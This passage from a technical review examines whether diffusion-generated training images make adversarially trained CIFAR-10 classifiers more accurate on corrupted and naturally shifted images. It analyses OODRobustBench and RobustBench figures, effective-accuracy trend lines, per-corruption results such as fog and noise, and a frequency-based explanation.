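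This distance is hard to compute for real photographs, so Sehwag and colleagues used ARC, their measure of how well a network can tell real images from generated ones under attack. They proved that the distance is at least four times ARC. This lower bound can show that a generator is far from reality, but not that it is close. For example, DDPM's ARC of 0.06 implies only that the distance is at least 0.24. The theorem therefore adds little to the experimental evidence for ARC.

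The same bound applies to corrupted images if foggy test images replace clean ones. Even with a perfect generator of clean images, the full distance between clean and foggy images would remain, and it is far larger than the radius of a typical attack. The bound therefore offers no useful guarantee in fog, and improving the generator won't change that, although the classifier may still classify foggy images correctly.

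### Fewer feature directions

Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the most essential factor, although most work on generated data attributes the gain in robust accuracy to it. They base this on an analysis of the features that a classifier computes just before its final layer, in which they kept only the few directions along which these features vary most. The classification dimension is the smallest number of directions that preserves 99% of the original clean accuracy. They also recorded how many directions gave the highest robust accuracy.

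| WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 | Classification dimension | Directions for best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14 | 9 |
| With generated images | 11 | 11 |
| With feature alignment | 42 | 22 |
| With both | 15 | 23 |

When the network is trained with generated images, the information it needs for clean classification lies in 11 directions instead of 14. Huang and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that diffusion-generated images are easier to classify than real ones. On this view, generated images help partly because they are clear, typical examples of their class, and a network trained on them relies on fewer and more general features.

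The evidence for this is weak. A change from 14 to 11 is small, and the table doesn't show how much the numbers vary between training runs. Feature alignment also raises robust accuracy, but it triples the classification dimension when used without generated images. So a low dimension can't be necessary for a robust network, and it may be a side effect of training on generated images rather than the reason they work.

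Wang and colleagues varied the number of EDM sampling steps and found that better images from the same generator raise robust accuracy more. Even their worst images gave more than a third of the gain that the best ones gave over using no generated images. The most plausible reading is that almost any varied, correctly labelled images help somewhat, and that better images are needed for the rest of the gain. FID measures only part of what makes images better, since DDPM images raised robust accuracy more than StyleGAN2 images despite a worse FID.

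Relying on fewer feature directions could make a network more or less accurate on corrupted images. The network would lose less accuracy to blur if blur mainly disturbs the minor directions it ignores, but it would have fewer other directions to use if fog weakens the main ones. Of the explanations here, only this one could make a network better or worse on corrupted images than its clean accuracy suggests, but Huang and colleagues measured the dimensions only with clean and attacked images.

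### A prediction for corrupted images

The other explanations lead to the same prediction. A generator trained on clean images produces more clean images, which should reduce the errors that come from having too few examples but add no information about fog or blur beyond what the original photographs contain. Corruption accuracy should then rise roughly in line with clean accuracy, so the corruption drop should change little and effective accuracy should stay about the same. This is an inference from the theory, and none of the experiments described in this section tested it on corrupted images.

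The generated data that most closely matches the original may not always be the most useful. The toy model suggests an additional benefit for random noise. Some generator errors might also help by accident, as when blurry images prepare a classifier for blur. In simulations with Gaussian data, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) found that unlabelled examples from a shifted distribution reduced error under attack more than examples from the original one.

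A fair test would compare networks with the same design and training recipe, trained with and without generated images. The prediction would be wrong if those trained with generated images had clearly higher effective accuracy, especially on fog and blur.

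## Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and natural shifts with and without generated images

In theory, generated images should raise accuracy on shifted images by about as much as the gain in clean accuracy implies. OODRobustBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has the best data for checking this. In its most closely matched comparison, the network trained with generated images was 3.7 points more accurate on shifted images, and its higher clean accuracy accounts for about 3.2 of those points. Networks trained on images from a better diffusion model did somewhat better than predicted, but so did some networks trained on extra photographs.

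### How the benchmark compares networks

Li and colleagues took 187 of their 706 networks from RobustBench and other published work, and trained the other 519 themselves. On CIFAR-10, 396 networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks at a radius of 8/255 and 239 against ℓ2 attacks at a radius of 0.5. Most of the rest are ImageNet networks.

Each CIFAR-10 network classifies the original test set, the 75 versions in CIFAR-10-C, and four sets of images from other sources:

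- CIFAR-10.1 has 2,000 new photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 itself came from.
- CIFAR-10.2 has another 2,000 test photographs from the same collection.
- CINIC-10 has ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images. Its full test set also contains CIFAR-10 images, which Li and colleagues left out.
- CIFAR-10-R has artistic renditions of objects, also shrunk. It covers only eight of the ten classes, because its source has no matching aeroplanes or horses.

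Shifted accuracy gives half its weight to CIFAR-10-C and half to the four natural sets. Each natural set therefore counts for one eighth of the total and each corruption type for one thirtieth, so a one-point change on CIFAR-10-R changes the total almost four times as much as a one-point change on fog. CIFAR-10-R is also unusually hard, with robust accuracy falling by 38 points on average, compared with 18 points over all the shifts.

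Running AutoAttack on 80 test sets per network would take too long, so Li and colleagues measured the benchmark's robust accuracies with MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On the original test sets, accuracies under the two attacks differed by an average of only 0.16 points.

OODRobustBench dropped networks whose clean and robust accuracy added up to less than 110, then fitted separate trend lines for each type of training to the remaining 557. For most shifts, the line explained more than 90% of the variation between networks in both clean and robust accuracy. The trend in robust accuracy was less expected because, according to the OODRobustBench website, clean and robust accuracy often move in opposite directions, so a trend in one did not guarantee a trend in the other. RobustBench had found similar trends earlier, but only for three shifts and 39 networks.

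The fit is worse for CIFAR-10-R and a few corruptions, especially when the weaker networks are left out. This is a problem because the networks trained on generated images are among the strongest.

### One network design, three training sets

The closest comparison is between three WideResNet-70-16 networks, all trained at 8/255. One was trained only on CIFAR-10, one also on DDPM images, and one also on photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images.

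| Additional training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Clean minus shifted (points) | Effective accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29 | 66.98 | 18.31 | −0.56 |
| Generated | 88.74 | 70.68 | 18.06 | −0.08 |
| Photographs | 91.10 | 73.24 | 17.86 | +0.26 |

These figures are enough to recover the line that Li and colleagues used. Subtracting effective accuracy from shifted accuracy gives the line's prediction, which is 67.54% with no additional images, 70.76% with generated images and 72.98% with photographs. From the top row to the bottom, the prediction rises by 5.44 points while clean accuracy rises by 5.81, so the slope is about 0.94:

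$$\text{predicted shifted accuracy} \approx 0.936 \times \text{clean accuracy} - 12.3$$

The network trained with generated images has 3.45 points more clean accuracy than the one trained without them. Multiplying this by the slope predicts a difference of 3.2 points in shifted accuracy. The actual difference is 3.7 points, so clean accuracy leaves about half a point unexplained. For photographs, clean accuracy explains 5.4 of the 6.3 points. The share explained is 87% in both cases.

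Each extra point of clean accuracy came with about the same gain in shifted accuracy for generated images (1.07 points) as for photographs (1.08 points). The network trained with extra photographs is better on shifted images mainly because it is better on clean ones. It may also have had an advantage in this test because those photographs come from the same collection as CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which make up a quarter of the score.

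Generated images barely change the drop in accuracy from clean to shifted images, which is 18.3 points without them and 18.1 with them. They still raise accuracy on shifted images by 3.7 points, which is a worthwhile gain. But even for a network with 100% clean accuracy, the line predicts a shifted accuracy of only 81.3%, below the 83.5% of CARD-Deck, the ensemble built to withstand corruption.

The same calculation works for robust accuracy.

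| Additional training images | Robust accuracy, original test set (%) | Robust accuracy, shifted images (%) | Loss under shift (points) | Effective adversarial robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.24 | 35.90 | 21.34 | +0.30 |
| Generated | 66.24 | 42.76 | 23.48 | +0.74 |
| Photographs | 66.03 | 42.58 | 23.45 | +0.71 |

Here the line has a slope of about 0.71 and predicts 66% for a network with perfect robust accuracy on the original test set. This matches the ceiling that Li and colleagues published, which suggests that the recovered line is right.

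With generated images, robust accuracy is 9.0 points higher on the original test set and 6.9 points higher on shifted images, slightly more than the 6.4 points the line predicts. Because the line's slope is well below one, the drop in robust accuracy under shift is still 2.1 points larger with generated images.

### Why Li and colleagues found "limited or no benefit"

The benchmark paper's introduction lists extra data among several techniques that have "limited or no benefit". A later section reports that extra data improves both robust accuracy on shifted images and effective adversarial robustness. The two statements concern different questions, though they seem to conflict.

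The introduction is about raising robust accuracy on shifted images above what the line predicts. Generated images increased that excess very slightly, from 0.30 to 0.74 points. The later section also covers the total gain of 6.9 points, nearly all of which the line predicts. "Limited benefit" fairly describes the 0.44-point increase in the excess but is misleading as a description of the total gain.

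Li and colleagues also tested attacks that the networks had not trained against, including larger changes to each colour value and changes to an image's colours or shapes. Mean accuracy under these attacks was 29.4% with no additional images, 33.7% with generated images and 34.0% with photographs. These results were 2.18, 2.13 and 1.67 points below a fitted line that predicts accuracy under these attacks from robust accuracy. Generated images therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks about as much as the higher robust accuracy predicts. Li and colleagues saw a clear advantage for photographs only in the distance from this line.

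Both statements are about accuracy under attack. For unattacked images, such as photographs taken in fog, the relevant figure is the half-point gain in effective accuracy.

### Better generators and other networks

The benchmark also includes the networks that Wang and colleagues trained on EDM images in 2023. The next table compares them with other networks trained at 8/255. Li and colleagues published effective accuracy for only some of these networks, so the other values come from the line recovered above and could be off by about 0.1 because of rounding. HAT and AWP are variants of adversarial training.

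| Network from | Design | Additional images | Clean (%) | Shifted (%) | Effective accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | WideResNet-34-20 | None | 85.3 | 66.5 | −1.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.9 | 66.5 | −0.7 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.3 | 67.0 | −0.6 |
| HAT | WideResNet-28-10 | DDPM | 88.1 | 69.4 | −0.8 |
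| Sehwag and colleagues | ResNet-152 | DDPM | 87.2 | 69.2 | −0.1 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | DDPM | 88.7 | 70.7 | −0.1 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | DDPM | 88.5 | 70.6 | 0.0 |
| AWP | WideResNet-28-10 | Photographs | 88.2 | 69.8 | −0.5 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 91.1 | 73.2 | +0.3 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 92.2 | 74.8 | +0.8 |
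| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | EDM | 92.4 | 75.0 | +0.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | EDM | 93.2 | 76.0 | +1.0 |

The larger EDM network provides the strongest evidence in favor of generated images. Its shifted accuracy is 9.0 points higher than that of the WideResNet-70-16 trained with no additional images, while the line predicts a gain of 7.5 points. Its accuracy drops 17.2 points from clean to shifted images, compared with 18.3 for that network. Its shifted accuracy is also 5.3 points higher than that of the DDPM network of the same design, while clean accuracy predicts a gain of 4.2 points.

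This could mean that better generated images give some protection against shifts beyond that expected from clean accuracy, but the networks trained on photographs make that less likely. The one from Rebuffi and colleagues has almost the same clean accuracy as the smaller EDM network and the same effective accuracy, +0.8. If EDM images offered special protection, we would expect the EDM network to have higher effective accuracy.

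A simpler explanation is that the line is too flat at the top. Li and colleagues fitted it mostly to networks they trained themselves, which are generally weaker than the published ones. All four networks in the table with a clean accuracy above 91% lie above the line, regardless of which additional images they used. A curve that bent slightly upwards might fit them all. These explanations are hard to tell apart without a network that reaches 92% or 93% clean accuracy with the same training method and no additional images.

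An earlier result also suggests that the amount of data alone has little effect on effective robustness to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found that ordinary networks trained on only part of the training set were less accurate on both the original and the shifted images, but stayed on the same trend between the two accuracies, so their effective robustness did not change. Larger and more varied datasets did raise effective robustness, but only a little. Images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 are probably more like extra data of the same kind than like a more varied dataset.

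Under attack, the EDM networks do worse on shifted images than the line predicts. The larger one has a robust accuracy of 70.7% on the original test set and 44.4% on shifted images, where the line predicts 45.2%. The DDPM network of the same design is 0.7 points above the line. The gain in robust accuracy from DDPM to EDM, for which these networks are known, is therefore 4.5 points on the original test set but only 1.6 points on shifted images, about half of what the line predicts.

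### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Each row in these tables is a single network, and no training run was repeated with different random seeds. This matters because the differences in effective accuracy are small. HAT and one of the networks from Rebuffi and colleagues are both WideResNet-28-10s trained with DDPM images, yet their effective accuracies are −0.8 and −0.1. That 0.7-point gap is larger than the half point that generated images appeared to add.

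The three WideResNet-70-16 networks in the closest comparison also come from different papers. Li and colleagues credit all three to one 2020 paper in their table on extra data, but elsewhere they credit the network trained on generated images to a 2021 paper by Gowal and colleagues, which lists the other two as earlier results. The team had improved its training recipe by the time it trained the network on generated images. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained the same design without additional images in 2021, clean accuracy was 86.0%, up from 85.3%. Part of the 3.7-point gain in shifted accuracy could therefore come from the recipe.

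Changes to the training recipe can have effects of this size. Li and colleagues compared WideResNet-34-10 networks that differed in data augmentation, the random changes made to training images. With simple random crops, clean accuracy was 86.5% and effective accuracy was −0.58. With TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen change to each image, they were 87.0% and +0.73. The 1.3-point gain in effective accuracy involved no generated images and is nearly three times the gain attributed to them in the closest comparison.

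Network size seems to matter less. Across three networks from Rebuffi and colleagues, all trained with DDPM images, effective accuracy rises only from −0.10 to +0.11 as size increases from 36 million to 415 million parameters. The type of network may matter more, since a vision transformer trained with simple random crops and no generated images has an effective accuracy of +0.86, though its clean accuracy is only 83.2%.

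Most of the evidence still suggests that generated images add a little robustness beyond what clean accuracy explains. The networks in the table without additional images have effective accuracies between −1.1 and −0.6, and all but one of those with DDPM images are close to zero. Determining whether the true gain is nearer zero or one point would require several pairs of networks trained identically except for the generated images.

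### Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks

Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks at a radius of 0.5 usually have higher clean accuracy than those trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. Li and colleagues did not publish effective accuracies for the ℓ2 networks, so the table gives the drop in accuracy from clean to shifted images. All five networks are WideResNet-70-16s.

| Network from | Additional images | Clean (%) | Shifted (%) | Clean minus shifted (points) |
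|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | None | 90.89 | 74.71 | 16.18 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | DDPM | 92.41 | 75.95 | 16.46 |
| Gowal and colleagues | Photographs | 94.74 | 78.78 | 15.96 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | Photographs | 95.74 | 79.90 | 15.84 |
| Wang and colleagues | EDM | 95.54 | 80.04 | 15.50 |

The pattern is similar. The network trained with DDPM images has 1.5 points more clean accuracy and 1.2 points more shifted accuracy, so the drop from clean to shifted accuracy is slightly larger. The network trained with EDM images has 4.7 points more clean accuracy and 5.3 points more shifted accuracy, so the drop is 0.7 points smaller. On both measures, the EDM network is within 0.2 points of the best network trained with photographs.

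Comparing networks with the same clean accuracy requires no fitted line. Three of the ℓ2 networks have a clean accuracy of about 90.9%. Sehwag and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10, trained with DDPM images, has a shifted accuracy of 74.0%, compared with 73.9% for a ResNet-50 with plain adversarial training and 74.7% for the WideResNet-70-16 without additional images. At this clean accuracy, generated images gave no visible advantage.

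Robust accuracy again rises more on the original test set than on shifted images. Compared with the network trained without additional images, the EDM network is 10.5 points higher on the original test set (85.0% against 74.5%) and 8.6 points higher on shifted images (60.8% against 52.2%).

### CIFAR-10-C on its own

Shifted accuracy combines corruptions with natural shifts, so it can't show whether generated images help with corruption in particular. RobustBench ranks networks by accuracy on CIFAR-10-C alone. In August 2025, that ranking included six adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 networks, four of them trained with extra photographs. No network in the ranking appears to have been trained with images from a diffusion model.

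The RobustBench leaderboard's column for extra data doesn't identify networks trained on generated images. In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues list the DDPM networks of Rebuffi and colleagues and of Sehwag and colleagues as having no extra data, presumably because they were trained without outside photographs. An entry marked that way could therefore have trained on 50,000 images or on 50 million. Clean accuracy is a better guide, and no entry in the corruption ranking matches the clean accuracy of the networks known to have used generated images.

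The ranking does show what extra photographs do. The best corruption accuracy of any entry is 92.78%.

| Attack in training | Extra photographs | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Corruption drop (points) | Points below the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | No | 85.29 | 76.37 | 8.92 | 16.41 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Yes | 91.10 | 81.84 | 9.26 | 10.94 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Yes, 2021 recipe | 92.23 | 82.82 | 9.41 | 9.96 |
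| ℓ2, 0.5 | No | 90.90 | 84.90 | 6.00 | 7.88 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Yes | 94.74 | 87.68 | 7.06 | 5.10 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Yes, 2021 recipe | 95.74 | 88.23 | 7.51 | 4.55 |

With extra photographs, corruption accuracy at 8/255 is 5.5 points higher, and the gap to the best entry shrinks by a third. The drop in accuracy under corruption grows slightly but stays near 9 points, and for the ℓ2 networks it grows by 1.1 points. The photographs therefore reduced the penalty only if it is measured as the gap to the best entry.

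The extra photographs helped the ℓ∞ networks most on natural shifts, where average accuracy was 57.6% without them and 64.6% with them, a gain of 7.1 points. The gain was 5.5 points on corrupted images and 5.8 points on clean ones. The natural-shift figures are averages over four sets, calculated from the two benchmarks by doubling shifted accuracy and subtracting RobustBench's corruption accuracy. This assumes that both teams measured CIFAR-10-C in the same way, which seems likely.

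The gain in effective accuracy from photographs thus seems to come from the natural shifts. The pattern is stronger in the ℓ2 networks, which gain 5.4 points on natural shifts and 2.8 on corruptions. One likely reason is that half of the natural sets come from the same collection as the photographs.

For the DDPM network, only the average of corruption accuracy and accuracy on natural shifts is available. If its corruption drop lies between those of the two ℓ∞ networks on either side of it in clean accuracy, its corruption accuracy would be about 79.6% and its accuracy on natural shifts about 61.7%. By the same reasoning, the larger EDM network would have a corruption accuracy of about 84%, still almost 9 points below the best entry. These estimates assume that generated images affect corruption accuracy in the same way as photographs, which is itself in question.

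Adversarial training can reach similar accuracy without generated images. The ranking includes a WideResNet-34-10 from 2022 that was trained adversarially with stronger augmentation and no extra photographs. Its clean accuracy is 88.71%, nearly the same as the DDPM network's, and its corruption accuracy is 80.12%.

### The missing measurements

The papers that introduced the main networks trained with generated images focus on clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Sehwag and colleagues name clean and robust accuracy as their two key measures and also report certified accuracy.

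*Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (2024) comes close to comparing accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with and without generated images. It proposes a new form of adversarial training, but tests it on CIFAR-10-C only with networks trained on the original CIFAR-10 images. For networks trained with a million DDPM or EDM images, it reports clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (December 2025) still described the effect of generated training data on corruption robustness as little studied.

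Testing a finished network on CIFAR-10-C means classifying 750,000 small images with no attack. This takes trivial compute next to the estimated 6,000 GPU hours that Huang and colleagues spent on their experiments, so compute can't be the reason the corruption accuracies are missing. Many of the networks are public. Li and colleagues must already have corruption accuracies for several of these networks, because they needed those figures to calculate shifted accuracy, but their main tables give only the average.

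Recent work on adversarial training sometimes reports shifts separately. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially trained an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 without generated images. Its accuracy was 85.0% on clean images, 72.8% on CIFAR-10.1, 69.6% on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity and 60.6% on the ImageNet part of CINIC-10. Accuracy therefore fell more on CINIC-10 than under the most severe corruptions, even though the network had seen ImageNet photographs during pretraining.

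Before adversarial training, the same transformer scored 96.3% on clean images and 77.0% on the most severe corruptions. Adversarial training narrowed this gap from 19.3 to 15.5 points, but also lowered accuracy on the corrupted images by 7.4 points. Repeating this test on a transformer adversarially trained with and without generated images would show how much of those 7.4 points the generated images can recover.

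## Which corruptions improve and which do not

Average corruption accuracy hides large differences between corruption types. Adversarial training makes a classifier much more accurate on noisy or pixelated images but much less accurate on images with thick fog. Nobody appears to have published accuracy by corruption type for two otherwise identical networks trained with and without generated images, so we can only infer how generated images change this pattern. They probably recover most of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on brightened images, but there is little reason to expect them to fix the loss in thick fog.

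### Gains and losses by type

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for a plain network and an adversarially trained one. The last column of the table is for a third network, trained on images with the fine detail removed by a low-pass filter and without adversarial attacks. Each figure is a mean over five severities, and the differences were calculated before rounding.

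| Test images | Plain (%) | Adversarial (%) | Difference (points) | Low-pass filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | −9.0 | 92.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | +23.4 | 87.7 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | +15.0 | 74.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | +14.5 | 60.0 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | +12.1 | 91.6 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 81.8 | +11.4 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | +9.4 | 89.3 |
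| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 85.4 | +5.3 | 84.1 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 82.8 | +2.3 | 89.9 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | −0.3 | 86.1 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.6 | −1.0 | 90.6 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 82.6 | −2.5 | 86.9 |
| Elastic stretching | 86.0 | 81.8 | −4.2 | 88.4 |
| Contrast | 82.2 | 77.0 | −5.2 | 69.2 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | −7.9 | 90.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | −17.3 | 81.9 |
| Average of the 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | +3.7 | 83.0 |

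This list replaces two of the usual 15 corruptions, Gaussian noise and frost, with speckle noise and Gaussian blur, so its averages are not comparable with RobustBench's.

The adversarially trained network is 9 points behind on clean images, and fog is the only corruption in the table that widens this deficit. The network is 7.9 points behind on brightened images, but this deficit carries over from clean images, since brightening barely lowers the network's accuracy.

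Accuracy can improve substantially over the plain network and still be low. Impulse noise has one of the largest gains in the table because the plain network does so badly on it, but it is still the corruption on which the adversarially trained network does worst.

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on the averaging method. Yin and colleagues also divided the adversarially trained network's error on each corruption by the plain network's error, then averaged the ratios. The average was 1.08, which makes adversarial training look slightly harmful despite its higher average accuracy. Ratios give a lot of weight to easy corruptions such as brightness, where the plain network gets 5% of images wrong and the adversarially trained one gets 13% wrong.

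The losses on fog and contrast also depend on severity. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports accuracy at each severity level.

| Severity | Fog: plain (%) | Fog: adversarial (%) | Contrast: plain (%) | Contrast: adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 84.7 | 94.2 | 84.6 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 79.2 | 93.7 | 82.1 |
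| 4 | 91.7 | 68.4 | 92.5 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 85.7 | 55.3 |

In the lightest fog, the adversarially trained network is about 8 points behind, roughly its deficit on clean images. In the heaviest fog, it is 32 points behind. Higher clean accuracy could plausibly close the gap in the lightest fog, but most of the gap in the heaviest fog has another cause.

The two papers report different drops in accuracy on contrast. Their figures for the adversarially trained network match to within about 0.1 points, so both teams almost certainly tested the same one, which Mądry and colleagues had released. But the plain network of Ford and colleagues averages 92.2% on contrast, and that of Yin and colleagues only 82.2%. The drop is therefore either 15 points or 5, depending on the plain network, which makes a single pair of networks weak evidence about a single corruption.

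### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting images into waves. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves carry texture and fine detail. For a clean image X and its corrupted version C(X), the share of the change that lies in high frequencies is

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

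where H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Random noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph does. Blur removes or alters fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low frequencies. When Yin and colleagues plotted this share against the change in accuracy for each corruption, adversarial training tended to help where the share was high and hurt where it was low.

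A more direct test of the idea added one wave at a time to 1,000 test images, always with the same overall strength. The plain network was very sensitive to every wave except those with the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high-frequency waves but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest-frequency ones. When random noise was confined to the very lowest frequencies, the plain network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

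The low-pass network in the first table gives some evidence that removing fine detail causes gains on blur and pixelation and losses on fog and contrast, because it showed both without adversarial training. It gained less on noise than the adversarially trained network did, so adversarial training must do more than make a network ignore fine detail.

Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so their fine detail is faint and a small attack can easily swamp it. Training on attacks therefore pushes a network towards low frequencies. In the linear model of Xing and colleagues, the robust classifier likewise relies less on directions in which images vary little. Yin and colleagues found that successful attacks on the plain network spread over all frequencies, while those on the adversarially trained network shifted towards the low ones.

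The frequency explanation works less well for low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added "fog noise", random noise with the same strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, though it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much accuracy but can't ignore low ones, because they contain most of the image.

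The losses on fog and contrast don't seem specific to one attack setting. Kireev and colleagues also saw them in networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, and varying the radius did not remove them. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a comparison of 36 vision models, similarly reports that ResNet-50s with adversarial fine-tuning were more robust to changes in structure but not to changes in colour.

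Training can improve robustness to noise without these losses. In tests by Yin and colleagues, AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image transformations during training, raised accuracy over the plain network on shot noise (to 78.3%), fog (to 94.6%) and contrast (to 95.3%), even with its contrast and brightness operations removed. However, the AutoAugment network was not adversarially trained.

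### What generated images might change

Li and colleagues show accuracy by corruption type only in scatter plots and give no numbers for a matched pair of models. The RobustBench corruption leaderboard lists only averages.

We can roughly estimate accuracy under each corruption if generated images only raise clean accuracy. We assume that they raise it to 93.25%, the clean accuracy of Wang and colleagues' largest network, and that under each corruption the network keeps the same share of its clean accuracy as the adversarially trained network in the tables above.

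| Corruption | Points behind plain training, at 87.25% clean accuracy | Points behind, at 93.25% clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Fog, all severities | 17.3 | 12.3 |
| Fog, heaviest | 32.4 | 29.4 |

On this assumption, generated images nearly eliminate the loss on brightened images but barely reduce it in heavy fog, though the real figures could differ a good deal. Among adversarially trained networks, clean accuracy predicts accuracy under Gaussian noise fairly well. Li and colleagues found that it explains 84% of the variation in these networks (and almost none in plain networks). It predicts accuracy under fog and contrast changes less well, especially among the best networks.

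I see no strong reason for generated images to change which frequencies a network relies on, because the attack during training is the same and obscures fine detail in generated images as easily as in real ones.

Huang and colleagues came closest to a direct measurement by studying the features inside a diffusion model. They trained a simple classifier on those features, attacked it with 20 steps of PGD and split the resulting changes by frequency. High frequencies mattered much less than for a plain network, and the pattern resembled that of an adversarially trained one. But a classifier trained on the diffusion model's images doesn't necessarily learn the same features.

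Huang and colleagues also compared two classifiers trained on generated images, one of which used their feature alignment method. Alignment made the classifier less sensitive to small input changes, most of all at low frequencies. When they aligned it with features from a network trained to classify noisy images, sensitivity to middle and high frequencies rose. Lower sensitivity at low frequencies might help in fog, but sensitivity was measured only for tiny changes, and fog is a much larger one. Because both classifiers were trained on generated images, the comparison can't isolate the effect of those images.

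Released networks would allow a much better test:

1. Take the WideResNet-70-16 networks trained at 8/255 with no additional images, with DDPM images, with EDM images and with extra photographs.
2. Measure accuracy without an attack on all 75 parts of CIFAR-10-C, and report every type and severity separately.
3. Compute effective accuracy for each corruption separately, with lines fitted to other adversarially trained networks.
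4. Repeat the single-wave test of Yin and colleagues on the same networks.

If generated images only raise clean accuracy, effective accuracy should be close to zero for every corruption. If it were clearly positive in heavy fog for networks trained on generated images, but not for the network trained on photographs, that would suggest that generated images do more than raise clean accuracy. Each part of CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 images, so sampling error is only about half a point. Differences between training recipes are a larger concern, and the ten-point disagreement over contrast shows that the test needs several networks of each kind.

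### Losses under attack

Li and colleagues report some robust accuracy figures by corruption type. They corrupted each image first and then let an attack change the result by up to 8/255. The figures for fog, for example, therefore measure accuracy on foggy images that have also been attacked, not accuracy on fog alone.

For the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy fell by an average of 30 points in fog and 32 under reduced contrast, compared with 18 across all the shifts. It fell by only 12 points under impulse noise, 9 under Gaussian noise and 8 under shot noise. This ordering is roughly what the frequency account predicts.

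Part of the loss on fog and contrast probably occurs because these corruptions shrink the differences between light and dark while the attack stays the same size. If a corruption halves an image's contrast, an 8/255 attack on the faded image is about as strong as a 16/255 attack on the original. More training images can't change that, although a better network may withstand the stronger attack more often. On ImageNet, ten extra points of robust accuracy tend to bring only about one point on fog.

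### One network that fails under noise

Noise usually does less harm than other corruptions, but Li and colleagues found an exception in a network trained with generated images. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli had trained this WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and DDPM images using HAT, their variant of adversarial training. Its robust accuracy is 60.9% on the original test set but collapses on noisy images.

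| Noise | Average loss of robust accuracy (points) | Loss for this network (points) | Robust accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse | 12 | 43 | 18 |
| Gaussian | 9 | 46 | 15 |
| Shot | 8 | 38 | 23 |

In OODRobustBench's ranking, the network falls from 22nd on the original test set to 57th once shifted images and unfamiliar attacks count.

Rebuffi and colleagues also used DDPM images to train a network of the same design, and its robust accuracy on the original test set is almost the same (60.9%). On shifted images, its robust accuracy is 38.5%, compared with 35.1% for the HAT network. The three noise types can account for nearly all of that 3.4-point gap. The HAT network loses a total of 98 points more on them than the average network does. Averaged over 15 corruptions, the difference is 6.5 points. Corruptions count for half of the score, so this becomes 3.3 points in the score.

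Without an attack, the two networks have nearly the same shifted accuracy, about 69.4%. A collapse of similar size on noisy images alone should have made these accuracies differ, so the failure seems to occur only when the noise and the attack are combined. Someone who tested this network only on CIFAR-10-C, or only with AutoAttack on clean images, would probably have missed it.

Generated images can't be the whole cause. RobustBench has three other networks trained with HAT, including a ResNet-18 that also used generated images, and none of them fails this way. Li and colleagues think the problem is specific to that implementation or training run. But the ResNet-18 is a much smaller network, so it doesn't rule out a bad interaction between generated images, HAT and a wide network.

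Similar failures also occur for other reasons. Li and colleagues consistently saw them in networks adversarially trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, another augmentation method, and suspect the cause is an image operation that only those two use. Networks trained with a recipe from Debenedetti and colleagues consistently fail under Gaussian and shot noise, but that recipe combines so many techniques that the cause is unclear. In tests by Yin and colleagues, AutoAugment improved a plain network's accuracy on noisy images, so a training method can help with noisy images when there is no attack and still leave a network unusually weak when someone attacks them.

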